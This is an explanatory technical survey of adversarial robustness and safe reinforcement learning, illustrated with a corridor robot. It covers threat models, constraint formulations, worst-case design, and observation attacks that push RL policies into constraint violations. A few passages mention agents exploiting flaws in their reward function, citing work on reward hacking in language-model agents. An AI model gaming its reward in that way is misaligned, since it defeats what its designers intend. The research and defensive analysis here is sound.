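# Adversarial robustness and safe reinforcement learning: shared methods and different threat models

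## Basic concepts of adversarial examples, policies and constraints

Adversarial robustness research studies inputs chosen to make a machine learning system fail. Safe reinforcement learning studies systems that learn by trial and error to earn a reward while keeping some measure of harm within a stated limit. The learned system is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters) that training sets from data or experience.

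One example can illustrate most of the basic terms. A wheeled robot must drive down a corridor as fast as it can without touching the walls. It has 200 range sensors, each measuring the distance to the nearest surface in one direction, and a neural network turns their readings into a steering angle and a speed.

### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a model gives a wrong or harmful output. For the robot, this could be a set of distance readings, each off by at most a centimetre, that makes the network steer into the wall.

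By 2004, before the term "adversarial example" existed, researchers had noted that spammers could get past simple spam filters by adding innocent words to a message. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently. Their results show that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On a sample of handwritten digits, changes chosen this way, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, cut accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

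In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) traced adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks in high-dimensional spaces. Suppose a robot's steering were a weighted sum of 200 distance readings, and a one-centimetre error in any reading turned the wheels by 0.05 degrees. An adversary who shifts every reading by one centimetre, each in the direction that pushes the steering left, turns the wheels by 200 × 0.05 = 10 degrees. If the errors were the same size but had random signs, most would cancel, and the wheels would typically turn by about 0.7 degrees.

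The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the limit on the size of a change δ. Its meaning depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring that size. The max norm is the largest change to any single entry, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All inputs within distance ε of the original form the norm ball. If ε is one centimetre, the max-norm ball contains every case in which all 200 readings are wrong by up to one centimetre at once. The Euclidean ball of the same radius is much smaller. One reading can be off by a centimetre if the rest are correct, or all of them can be off by 0.07 centimetres.

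Goodfellow and colleagues tied ε to the precision of the sensor. An 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences. For the robot, the natural choice of ε would be the rated accuracy of its range sensors. If the sensors miss a glass door altogether, the error in their readings is far outside the ε-ball.

### Training against the worst case

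Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows with the model's error on an input x with correct answer y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

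The inner maximum is the greatest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause for a given input. The outer minimum is taken over the parameters, to make the average of these worst losses small. Attacks on a network address only the inner problem, while adversarial training addresses both. The min-max form comes from robust optimization, and Mądry and colleagues trace it back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

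The inner maximum has no simple formula for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient search. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each of the 200 readings, whether a slightly longer or shorter distance would raise the loss. The search starts at a random point in the ball and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, the search moves back to the nearest point inside it, which is the projection. The search repeats these steps until the loss levels off. It can also restart from other points and keep the result with the highest loss. In adversarial training, the network learns from the perturbed input instead of the original. This changes the network, so the search has to run again.

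If the search always found the true maximum, a low value of the training objective would guarantee robustness. To test how close the search comes, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers concede that isolated points with much higher loss may still exist, although gradient-based methods would seldom find them.

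This gap separates empirical from certified defences. An empirical defence has withstood the attacks that people have tried, but a better attack can lower its score. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes an image classifier that scores 48.4% under projected gradient search and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, with the same budget and the same 1,000 photographs. A certified defence has a proof that covers every point in the ball. The linear steering rule is the simplest case. Errors of one centimetre cannot turn the wheels by more than 10 degrees, whatever their signs, so a robot with 12 degrees to spare is safe from all of them. For deep networks, finding the exact worst case usually takes too much computation. Certification methods compute a cautious bound instead, so they may fail to certify an input that is safe.

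Empirical defences have improved a good deal, but they lower accuracy on unaltered images. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under their strongest attack. The most robust of 98 defended models that Bunzel (2026) compared in *VanillaBench* has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with a max-norm budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model.

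### Policies, returns and values

Unlike a classifier, which gives one output per input, the robot acts many times in a row, and each action changes what it senses next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP by its sets of states and actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor. In the corridor, the state is the robot's position, heading and speed, and the action is its steering and throttle. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, and the reward could be the number of metres gained in the step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

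A policy π is the rule, here the neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

where the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the robot gains one metre per step forever and γ is 0.99, the return is 100, and a metre gained a hundred steps from now counts as 0.37 metres. With γ at 0.9 the return is only 10 and that distant metre counts for practically nothing. A designer who sets γ too low gets a robot that takes no account of the bend at the end of the corridor.

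The value function gives the expected return from a state when the robot follows π from there on. Its average over starting states, written V<sub>r</sub>(π), is a single score for the whole policy. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Learning algorithms use this equation to improve their value estimates after a single step, without waiting for a run to end.

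The norm ball can also be used for policies, but this requires separate symbols for the true state and the observed state. Xu and colleagues write the true state as s and the observed state as s̃ = s + ε, where ε now denotes the perturbation itself. The policy chooses its action from s̃, but the robot moves according to s. False readings don't change the robot's surroundings, so they do harm only through the actions they cause. A perturbation can occur at every step of the run.

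### Costs and the Lagrangian method

A designer could try to prevent collisions through the reward alone, for example by subtracting 100 for each crash. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may still choose the crash if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere, or if the penalty has the wrong scale. The alternative is to count harm in a separate signal, the cost, and to put a limit on it. This gives the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name:

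$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le\kappa$$

Here V<sub>c</sub> is the expected total cost, computed the same way as V<sub>r</sub>, and κ (kappa) is the threshold. For the robot, the cost could be 1 for every step in which it touches a wall.

Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations and give a mathematical reason. Cost adds up over time just as reward does, so with equal discount factors a weighted mix of the two is again an ordinary value function, and existing algorithms can optimize it. The Lagrangian method relies on this. It moves the constraint into the objective with a weight λ, the multiplier:

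$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; V_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi)-\kappa\big)$$

After each batch of experience, the algorithm changes λ by a step size η times the violation, V<sub>c</sub> − κ, and keeps λ at or above zero. Bista describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. It rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls while the cost is below it.

Suppose the robot has only two policies. Fast driving earns 100 with an expected cost of 6, and steady driving earns 90 with an expected cost of 0.5. The threshold κ is 1, η is 0.1, and λ starts at 0. The Lagrangian score is 100 − 5λ for fast driving and 90 + 0.5λ for steady driving, so steady driving scores higher once λ exceeds about 1.82. Each fast batch raises λ by 0.5, so the robot drives fast for four batches, at six times the permitted cost, before λ reaches 2 and it slows down. Each steady batch then lowers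 λ by 0.05. After four of them λ is 1.8, and the robot speeds up again. From then on it alternates between one fast batch and ten steady ones. The average cost over that cycle is (6 + 10 × 0.5) / 11 = 1, which equals κ.

Real training runs show the same swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) observed that the standard update acts as integral control, which responds to accumulated error and so overshoots and oscillates. The paper added terms that respond to the current violation and to its rate of change. Oscillation remains a problem, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to damp it. Even a well-damped multiplier needs time to adapt, and the robot can hit walls in the meantime. The method also assumes one fixed set of dynamics, and can fail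 when reward and cost are each evaluated under their own worst-case dynamics.

### Kinds of constraint

An expected-cost limit restricts only an average, and very different behaviour can produce the same average. For example, suppose two robots have a threshold of 1. Robot A completes 99 out of 100 runs without contact but scrapes along the wall for 100 steps in the other run. Robot B touches the wall for one step in every run. Both have a mean cost of exactly 1. The table compares them under the main kinds of constraint in use.

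| Constraint | Requirement in the corridor | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Mean cost per run at most 1 | Met (1) | Met (1) |
| Probability of violation | At most 5% of runs touch a wall | Met (1%) | Broken (100%) |
| Tail risk | Mean cost of the worst tenth of runs at most 1 | Broken (10) | Met (1) |
| Total cost with certainty | Every run costs at most 1 | Broken | Met |
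| State-wise limit | No contact at any step | Broken | Broken |

The usual measure of tail risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst fraction α of runs. Some papers use α for the fraction of remaining runs, so the same quantity can appear as CVaR at 0.1 or at 0.9. Wachi and colleagues list one state-wise limit that bounds the expected cost at each step, which is still an average over runs, and stricter ones that must hold at every step with probability one.

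Some of these constraints imply others. The probability of ever touching the wall is at most the expected number of steps in contact. Wachi and colleagues use this to replace a probability limit, which is hard to optimize, with an expected-cost limit. To keep the chance of contact to at most 1% this way, the designer has to set κ to 0.01. The substitution is safe but can be very conservative. It rules out robot A, for example, even though that robot touches the wall in only 1% of its runs.

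Experiments have produced robots like A. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. In one task, a point robot drives to goals among hazards. Only Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which restricts each policy update by its estimated effect on cost, stayed within budget on average in this task, with a mean cost of 19. However, the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 139. CPO also earned a return of only 2.9, while three algorithms that exceeded the budget on average earned returns of about 25.

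Such a spread can also come from the starting position. In a simulated double pendulum, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found that algorithms with an average constraint learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They add the unspent part of the cost budget to the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out, and impose a large penalty once it is gone. In theory, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy of finite cost keeps every run within budget with probability one. In practice, training uses a finite penalty and finds only approximately optimal policies. Their pendulum policies stayed within the limit in the evaluation runs, but a few runs exceeded it on a harder navigation task.

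Tetteh and Fleming got worse results when they tried this budget-in-the-state approach and three other ways of tightening the constraint on their point-robot task. As the pressure to reduce cost grew, the return fell towards zero, yet the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above roughly 130. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept a good return. Tetteh and Fleming link this difference to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. However, at least one method succeeded on every running task and none did on any navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the results.

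## What the adversary is in each field

The costs in Tetteh and Fleming's simulations came from how the trained policies drove the robots, not from anyone trying to make them crash. Adversarial robustness research starts with the case where someone picks the inputs to cause a failure. A threat model specifies who or what causes failure, what it can change and by how much, what it knows, and its goal. Two fields can use the same formula with very different threat models, so a guarantee from one may mean little in the other.

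### The parts of a threat model

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks in terms of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. A comparison with fields that have no attacker must also specify the source of the danger, when it acts, whether it adapts to the policy, and which cases the guarantee covers.

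The survey sorts attackers' goals by the kind of security violation. An integrity attack makes the agent take a wrong action at a chosen moment, such as steering the wrong way in a bend, while it otherwise works normally. An availability attack stops the agent from doing its job, for example by corrupting the training data so it never learns to drive. A privacy attack extracts the training data or a copy of the policy. Most published integrity attacks on a trained agent try to lower its return, which is different from making it break a cost limit. If false readings make the corridor robot stop halfway, it loses much of its return without touching a wall.

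The channel is the part of the system through which the danger acts. In the corridor, a light shining into a range sensor changes the robot's observation, a slipping motor belt changes its action, and a wet floor changes its dynamics. A stuck bumper switch changes the cost signal, and false driving logs change the training data. Xu and colleagues cover several of these channels with one formula:

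$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{U\in\mathcal{F}}\;J(\pi,U)$$

U is the uncertain part of the problem, which can be the observed state, the action, the transition function or the reward. J is the expected return. F is the set of values that U may take, so the size of F is the budget.

In this formula the minimum comes after the choice of π, so it can depend on every detail of the policy. Demontis and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if it knows everything about the system. A gray-box attacker knows only some parts, such as the observations and rewards but not the learning algorithm, or learns the full state seconds late, after it has changed. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the system. Demontis and colleagues concede that white-box attacks are often unrealistic, but recommend them for worst-case tests. A robot that withstands every attack available to a fully informed attacker also withstands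 a less informed one with the same budget. A test supports that conclusion only to the extent that its search finds the true worst case.

The table gives these entries for five traditions. Robust MDPs are decision problems in which the designer knows only that the dynamics lie in an uncertainty set. Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs for model errors and outside forces of limited size. In online learning with adversarial losses, a learner picks an action in each round and then incurs a loss, with no assumption about where the losses come from. Each column describes the usual version of its tradition, and variants can differ in one or two entries.

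| | Adversarial machine learning | Standard safe RL (CMDP) | Robust MDPs | Robust control | Online learning with adversarial losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | A person | Exploration and the pull of reward | Errors in the estimated dynamics | Outside forces and model errors | Anything |
| Aim | Wrong output, low return, a target state, or stolen data | None | None, but the formula assumes the worst | None, but the design assumes the worst | Any, including the greatest possible loss |
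| Channel | Observations and training data, sometimes the surroundings | The agent's own actions | Transition probabilities, sometimes rewards | Forces, physical parameters, sensor noise | The loss of each action |
| Budget | Often a norm ball, set by convention | None (κ limits the cost, not a perturbation) | Uncertainty set, usually from data | Bound from measurement and physics | Losses within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 |
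| Knowledge | Often the whole network | None | The policy | The controller and the state | The algorithm and often past choices, but not the next random draw |
| Timing | Training or deployment | Training and deployment | Every step of a run | Every moment | Every round |
| Adapts to the policy | Yes, in strong tests | No | Yes | Yes, within the bound | In some versions |
| What the guarantee covers | Every input in the ball if certified, otherwise only the attacks people have tried | Expected cost under one set of dynamics | Expected return under every model in the set | Stability or safety under every allowed disturbance | Total loss compared with the best fixed action |

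### Exploration, ignorance and intent

A standard CMDP has no opponent, and the same transition function applies in every run. One hazard is the agent's own exploration. García and Fernández (2015) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that ε-greedy exploration can make a learning helicopter crash constantly. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε, and this ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget. Suppose the corridor robot steers at random in a tenth of its steps, and a fifth of these random commands send it into the wall. The chance of contact is then 2% per step and about 64% over a run of 50 steps.

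The other hazard is that maximizing reward pushes the policy toward the cost threshold. In the earlier example with fast and steady driving, the Lagrangian method settled on a mixture whose average cost was exactly the threshold of 1. Any cost left below the threshold could be used to drive faster, so the best permitted policy has no margin. If dust on the sensors raises the cost of steady driving from 0.5 to 0.6, the same mixture has an average cost of (6 + 10 × 0.6) / 11 ≈ 1.09, which exceeds the threshold.

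Control engineers call any bounded outside influence on a system's motion a "disturbance", whether or not anyone intends it. It can be a gust of wind or a person pushing a robot, and it can also represent the engineer's uncertainty about the exact parameters. The bound comes from physics. Suppose tests show that the friction coefficient μ between a robot's tyres and the floor lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The braking distance from speed v is v²/(2μg), where g is gravitational acceleration, so the robot needs between 0.25 and 0.51 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If it always starts to brake 0.6 metres before a wall, it stops in time on any floor in this range. The proof does not depend on why the floor is slippery, so it also covers a saboteur who splashes water on the floor but cannot lower μ below 0.4. Oil that lowers μ to 0.1 raises the braking distance to about 2 metres, and the proof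 no longer applies.

In robust MDPs, the danger also comes from not knowing the environment exactly, but the bound on that uncertainty is usually estimated from data. García and Fernández point out that designers often estimate a model from noisy or scarce data, and that the errors can be fatal in physical systems. An uncertainty set built from such data shrinks as the data grow. With a hundred times as many runs, a typical confidence interval for the probability of a wheel slip becomes ten times narrower. But the interval is based on past runs, and a saboteur can change how often wheels slip in later ones.

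In adversarial machine learning, the attacker's budget is often a convention. A max-norm budget of 8/255 makes scores on small photographs comparable, but no real attacker has to respect it. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) accept that simplified problems help research, but warn against concentrating on this one. Malware only has to get past the detector, even if it looks nothing like a harmless program, and someone who wants to beat a copyright filter can rotate the image. Demontis and colleagues describe an attack on a grasping robot that used a printed sticker with a conspicuous pattern. The attacker needed access only to the scene, not to the robot's sensors. A realistic budget for this attack would limit the sticker's area and position instead of the change to each pixel.

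Online learning assumes least about the source of danger, but it also promises something different. Its usual measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)-\min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a)$$

Here ℓ<sub>t</sub>(a) is the loss of action a in round t. If every action has a loss of 1 in each of 1,000 rounds, the learner's total loss is 1,000 and its regret is zero. Low regret means only that no single fixed action would have done much better against the same losses, so a robot with low regret can still hit walls.

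### The several meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" can refer to an actual attacker, an arbitrary sequence of losses, or a minimum in a formula. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists "robustness to adversaries" as a single problem. For this problem, it cites both Szegedy and colleagues' paper on altered images and a paper on bandits, a form of online learning in which the learner sees only the loss of the action it took.

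The friend-and-foe test in "AI Safety Gridworlds" resembles a bandit problem. The agent enters one of three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In the green room, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a foe makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. In the white room, the reward is placed at random. An agent that always opens the same box does very well in the green room and very badly in the red one. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin gets the reward half the time in either room. Even a foe that knew the agent's whole policy could not lower that rate without seeing the coin flip first. A threat model therefore needs to specify separately whether the adversary knows the policy and whether it knows the next random draw.

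Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms in these rooms. A2C, which learns action probabilities directly, settled on a random mixture and came close to the best possible result in all three. Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action and normally takes the best, learned in the red room to keep walking into a wall until a random exploratory step took it left or right. This worked while exploration was frequent, but did poorly once the share of random actions fell to 1%. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) models the adaptive foe as the second player in a game, who responds to the agent's strategy. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates action values without modelling the opponent, also failed to reach the optimum in this game.

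Elsewhere the adversary is only a way to compute a worst case. Xu and colleagues note that many robust methods are motivated by natural uncertainty but train an artificial attacker to imitate it. Such methods model worn motors and actuator noise, for example, as an opponent that alters the agent's actions to reduce its return.

A designer can even get an adversary without writing one down. García and Fernández report two proofs, by Osogami and by Moldovan and Abbeel, that maximizing an exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion, is equivalent to solving a robust MDP. For a single uncertain return R with probabilities p, a standard identity shows the connection:

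$$-\frac{1}{\rho}\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-\rho R}\big]\;=\;\min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q}[R]+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)\Big\}$$

The left side is a risk-averse score, in which a larger ρ gives bad outcomes more weight. On the right, an imaginary opponent replaces p with worse probabilities q and incurs a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far q is from p. Suppose driving close to the wall gives the robot a return of 100, or −100 if a wheel slips, and slips happen in 1% of runs. The mean return is 98. With ρ = 0.01, the score is 93.8, and the opponent's best choice of q raises the chance of a slip to about 7%. This opponent represents the designer's aversion to risk, rather than someone tampering with the floor.

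Sometimes the opponent is the agent itself. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, write that a learning system has an "adversarial relationship" with its reward function because it will use any flaw in that function to earn more reward. The term "worst case" can refer to the bad end of a distribution of costs, with no opponent involved. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, the method Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) present in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, estimates this distribution so as not to neglect its tail.

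### How published taxonomies place the two subjects

Suppose a robot scrapes a wall because its range sensor reads one centimetre too far. Dust on the lens could cause this error, and so could a stranger shining a lamp at the sensor. Whether the two incidents belong to the same field depends on how incidents are classified.

Amodei and colleagues limit their list of problems to accidents, meaning unintended harm that comes from poor design. They treat security, which concerns what a malicious adversary can do to a system, as a related problem, and separate it from abuse, in which the adversary controls the system and uses it against others. Safe exploration is on their list as a problem that remains when the designer has specified the right objective but the agent has learned too little. One approach they list for it is optimizing worst-case performance, so researchers can use the mathematics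 of an opponent without assuming malice.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. A company that audits its robot only against this taxonomy could therefore pass every item even if the robot's policy hits walls without any attack.

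Leike and colleagues class both adversaries and safe exploration as robustness problems. They give each test environment a reward, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designer wants. The problem is one of robustness if the two are identical and one of specification if they differ. An agent that becomes more robust usually earns more reward, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest that safety research should put specification first.

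Their own results complicate this for safe exploration. In the island task, a robot must reach a goal without entering the water, and it receives its distance from the water as a separate safety signal. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, because neither algorithm could use the safety signal. The reward corrected the final policy, but only after the harm that safe exploration should prevent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still applies the division to text versions of the same gridworlds, with language models as the agents.

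Hendrycks and colleagues cover both subjects but again separate them. They place adversaries under robustness, together with rare extreme events, and constraints under alignment. There, teaching a system to abide by constraints is one remedy for unintended consequences, along with caution and a preference for reversible actions. In their overview of hazards, work on unintended consequences helps with unknown and emergent dangers but not with adversaries, which suggests that a constrained policy needs a separate defence against attack. The two areas overlap when a learned model supplies the agent's objective. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this model must withstand the agent optimizing against it, much as a classifier must withstand an attacker.

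For García and Fernández, the worst case is part of safe reinforcement learning itself. They divide the field into methods that change the objective and methods that change exploration. The first group includes a constrained criterion, which covers CMDPs, and a worst-case criterion, which comes in two versions:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w\in\Omega^{\pi}}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,w}[R]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\pi}\min_{p\in P}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R]$$

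The left version takes the worst trajectory w that can occur under the policy, so it guards against bad luck even when the designer knows every probability. The right version takes the worst transition model p in an uncertainty set P, but still averages over chance outcomes within each model. Neither assumes that anyone intends harm. In this classification, pessimism and cost limits are alternative ways to express the same concern for safety.

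Xu and colleagues require trustworthy reinforcement learning to have three distinct properties: robustness against perturbations, safety in the sense of limiting devastating costs, and generalization to unseen environments. A self-driving car, for example, needs to withstand false camera input, avoid crashes during training and use, and cope with a new city. How these properties relate to each other is one of their open questions. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) also surveys safety and robustness together. A policy may pass a test for one property and fail a test for another, and only a test of cost under perturbation would show whether it stays safe when perturbed.

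### The dispute over worst-case assumptions

Critics of worst-case design argue that it makes policies needlessly cautious. García and Fernández, citing Mihatsch and Neuneier, consider the trajectory version too restrictive in general because it gives weight to severe but extremely rare events that may never happen. Suppose the corridor robot can drive close to the wall, which earns 100 without a slip and −100 with one, or take a slower route down the middle, which always earns 90. If the probability of a slip is p, the close route has a mean return of 100 − 200p, which is better than 90 whenever p is below 5%. A designer who considers only the worst run chooses the middle route for any p above zero, even one in a billion.

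Sometimes this caution lowers the average return only slightly. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger (1994) with two policies. Apart from a small term that both share, one has an average return of 311 and a worst return of 44, and the other has 310 for both. The worst-case choice gives up one point on average and avoids a possible shortfall of 266. Caution is harder to justify when the gap in average return is large or the bad event is very unlikely, but neither factor affects which policy the worst-case criterion selects.

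Learning can make the problem worse. Heger's worst-case version of Q-learning updates its estimate for action a in state s as follows:

$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big)$$

The estimate can fall but never rise. If the robot passes the wall safely a thousand times and then crashes once, the value of the close route stays at the crash level permanently. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett (2003) tested this rule in a simulated world with cliffs and random outcomes, and the agent was so pessimistic that it never reached the goal. Gaskett then tried a compromise that values the next state at (1 − β) times the value of its best action plus β times the value of its worst. Next to a cliff, where the best action might be worth 50 and the worst −100, β = 0.5 gives −25, so the agent still keeps away. In the experiment, the agent with β = 0.5 was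 about as pessimistic as with Heger's rule, though it reached the goal in some cases.

This evidence counts mainly against the trajectory version. Robust MDPs average over random outcomes, so their caution depends on the size of the uncertainty set. If the data put the slip probability between 1% and 3%, the route close to the wall has a worst-case mean of 94 and is still the robust choice. If the range extends to 10%, that mean falls to 80 and the robot moves to the middle. Xu and colleagues add that policies tend to be less conservative when the designer also knows something about how likely the different models are. Methods that use this information are called distributionally robust.

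Defenders of worst-case design reply that an average holds only for a fixed distribution, and an attacker can change the distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish unpredictable accidents from "carefully crafted and deceptive threats". Their examples are networks that detect intruders or malware, which fail if adversaries can adjust their behaviour to get past them. A detector that misses one file in a million has an excellent average, but an attacker who finds such a file can send it every time. In the corridor, a saboteur with oil can raise the chance of a slip from 1% to 100%, which lowers the mean return of the close route from 98 to −100. Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with digits support this argument, since small chosen changes did far more damage than heavy random noise.

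Compromises that work against bad luck can fail against an attacker for the same reason. Heger also proposed ignoring returns that occur with a probability below some α. This is sensible for natural slips, which stay rare, but an attacker can aim for the outcomes that the designer has ignored. A limit on tail risk includes rare events but still depends on their assumed frequency. On the close route, for example, the worst tenth of runs has a mean return of 80 if slips occur in 1% of runs, and −100 if they occur in 10%.

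Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that systems built for adversarial worst cases may cope better with random extreme events. Their criticism of small norm balls also limits this worst-case argument. For example, a proof that covers every sensor error up to one centimetre does not cover oil on the floor. Worst-case design protects against an attacker only if the set of disturbances it considers includes what the attacker can do, and a larger set brings back the excessive caution that García and Fernández describe.

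Choosing the criterion separately for each channel can reduce the conflict. If no one can tamper with the floor, the frequency of slips is stable, and an average or tail limit is reasonable. If strangers can point lamps at the sensors, past error rates are a poor guide, and a worst case over what a lamp can do is more appropriate. How much performance to give up for caution remains a matter of judgement. On the numbers above, the middle route scores 8 points less per run than the route close to the wall when there is no sabotage, and it does better on average only if saboteurs oil the floor in more than about 4% of runs. Past runs are not enough to determine how often that will happen, because saboteurs have more reason to bring oil once they know that the robot drives close to the wall.

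## Observation attacks that cause constraint violations

Most attacks on trained policies aim to lower the return, which need not cause violations. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studied policies that also have a cost limit. The paper found that some attacks lowered the reward without causing violations, while others raised the reward and made a robot break its limit in almost every step. All of these attacks change only the policy's observations, within a norm ball around the true state.

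### Why an attack on reward can leave a robot safe

Many constrained tasks reward behaviour that brings the robot close to its limit. In Car-Run, one of the simulated tasks that Liu and colleagues used, a car earns reward for covering distance quickly between two boundary lines. It incurs a cost at each step when it exceeds a speed limit or is outside the lines. An attacker can reduce the car's return by slowing it down, but this also keeps the car under the speed limit. Liu and colleagues' reward-minimizing attack reduced the car's return from 561 to 497 and its cost from 0.16 to zero. In three other tasks, the same attack left the mean cost at 1.17 or less, below the limit of 5.

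*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced another common attack, which ignores reward and selects the false reading that changes the policy's action the most. Hard braking and hard acceleration are both large changes of action, but only acceleration is likely to break a speed limit. In Car-Run, this action-difference attack lowered the return to 501 and left the cost at 0.04, while random noise within the same budget produced a cost of 16.7. In videos that accompany *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, a car that has to drive in a circle does the task badly under the action-difference attack but stays inside the safe region.

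Simulated drones were an exception. The action-difference attack raised their mean cost from 0 to 48 in one task and from 5 to 42 in another. A drone has to stabilize itself in the air, so a large change of action in any direction may send it off course.

### Tempting policies and the constraint boundary

Liu and colleagues explain the danger of high reward with the concept of a tempting policy. Let π* be the best safe policy, meaning the one with the highest return among all policies whose expected cost is at most κ. A policy π is tempting if it earns more than that:

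$$V_r(\pi) > V_r(\pi^*)$$

Every tempting policy violates the constraint. If one had a cost of at most κ, it would be a safe policy with a higher return than π*, which contradicts the definition of π*.

A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy. Otherwise the cost limit doesn't reduce the best possible return, and a designer could just maximize reward. Whether a problem is tempting depends on the threshold κ. In the earlier corridor example, fast driving earned 100 at a cost of 6, and steady driving earned 90 at a cost of 0.5. Fast driving is tempting if κ is 1, but it is the best safe policy if κ is 6.

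In a tempting problem, the best safe policy has an expected cost of exactly κ. To see why, suppose that π* had a cost below κ, and let π′ be a tempting policy. Before each run, the robot tosses a biased coin and follows π′ for the whole run with probability

$$\alpha=\frac{\kappa-V_c(\pi^*)}{V_c(\pi')-V_c(\pi^*)}$$

and π* otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is exactly κ, so it is safe, and its return is higher than that of π*. So π* was not the best safe policy after all. In the corridor, a robot that always drives steadily has 0.5 of its cost budget left. With κ = 1, α is 0.5 / 5.5 = 1/11, and the mixture earns 90.9 instead of 90.

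A policy is usually defined to depend only on the current state, and the coin is an addition to that definition. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result without the coin for problems with finitely many states and actions, provided that every policy that maximizes reward without regard to cost breaks the limit. For a neural network, the result holds only if the network can represent a best safe policy. The paper also points out that standard training methods often stop short of the limit.

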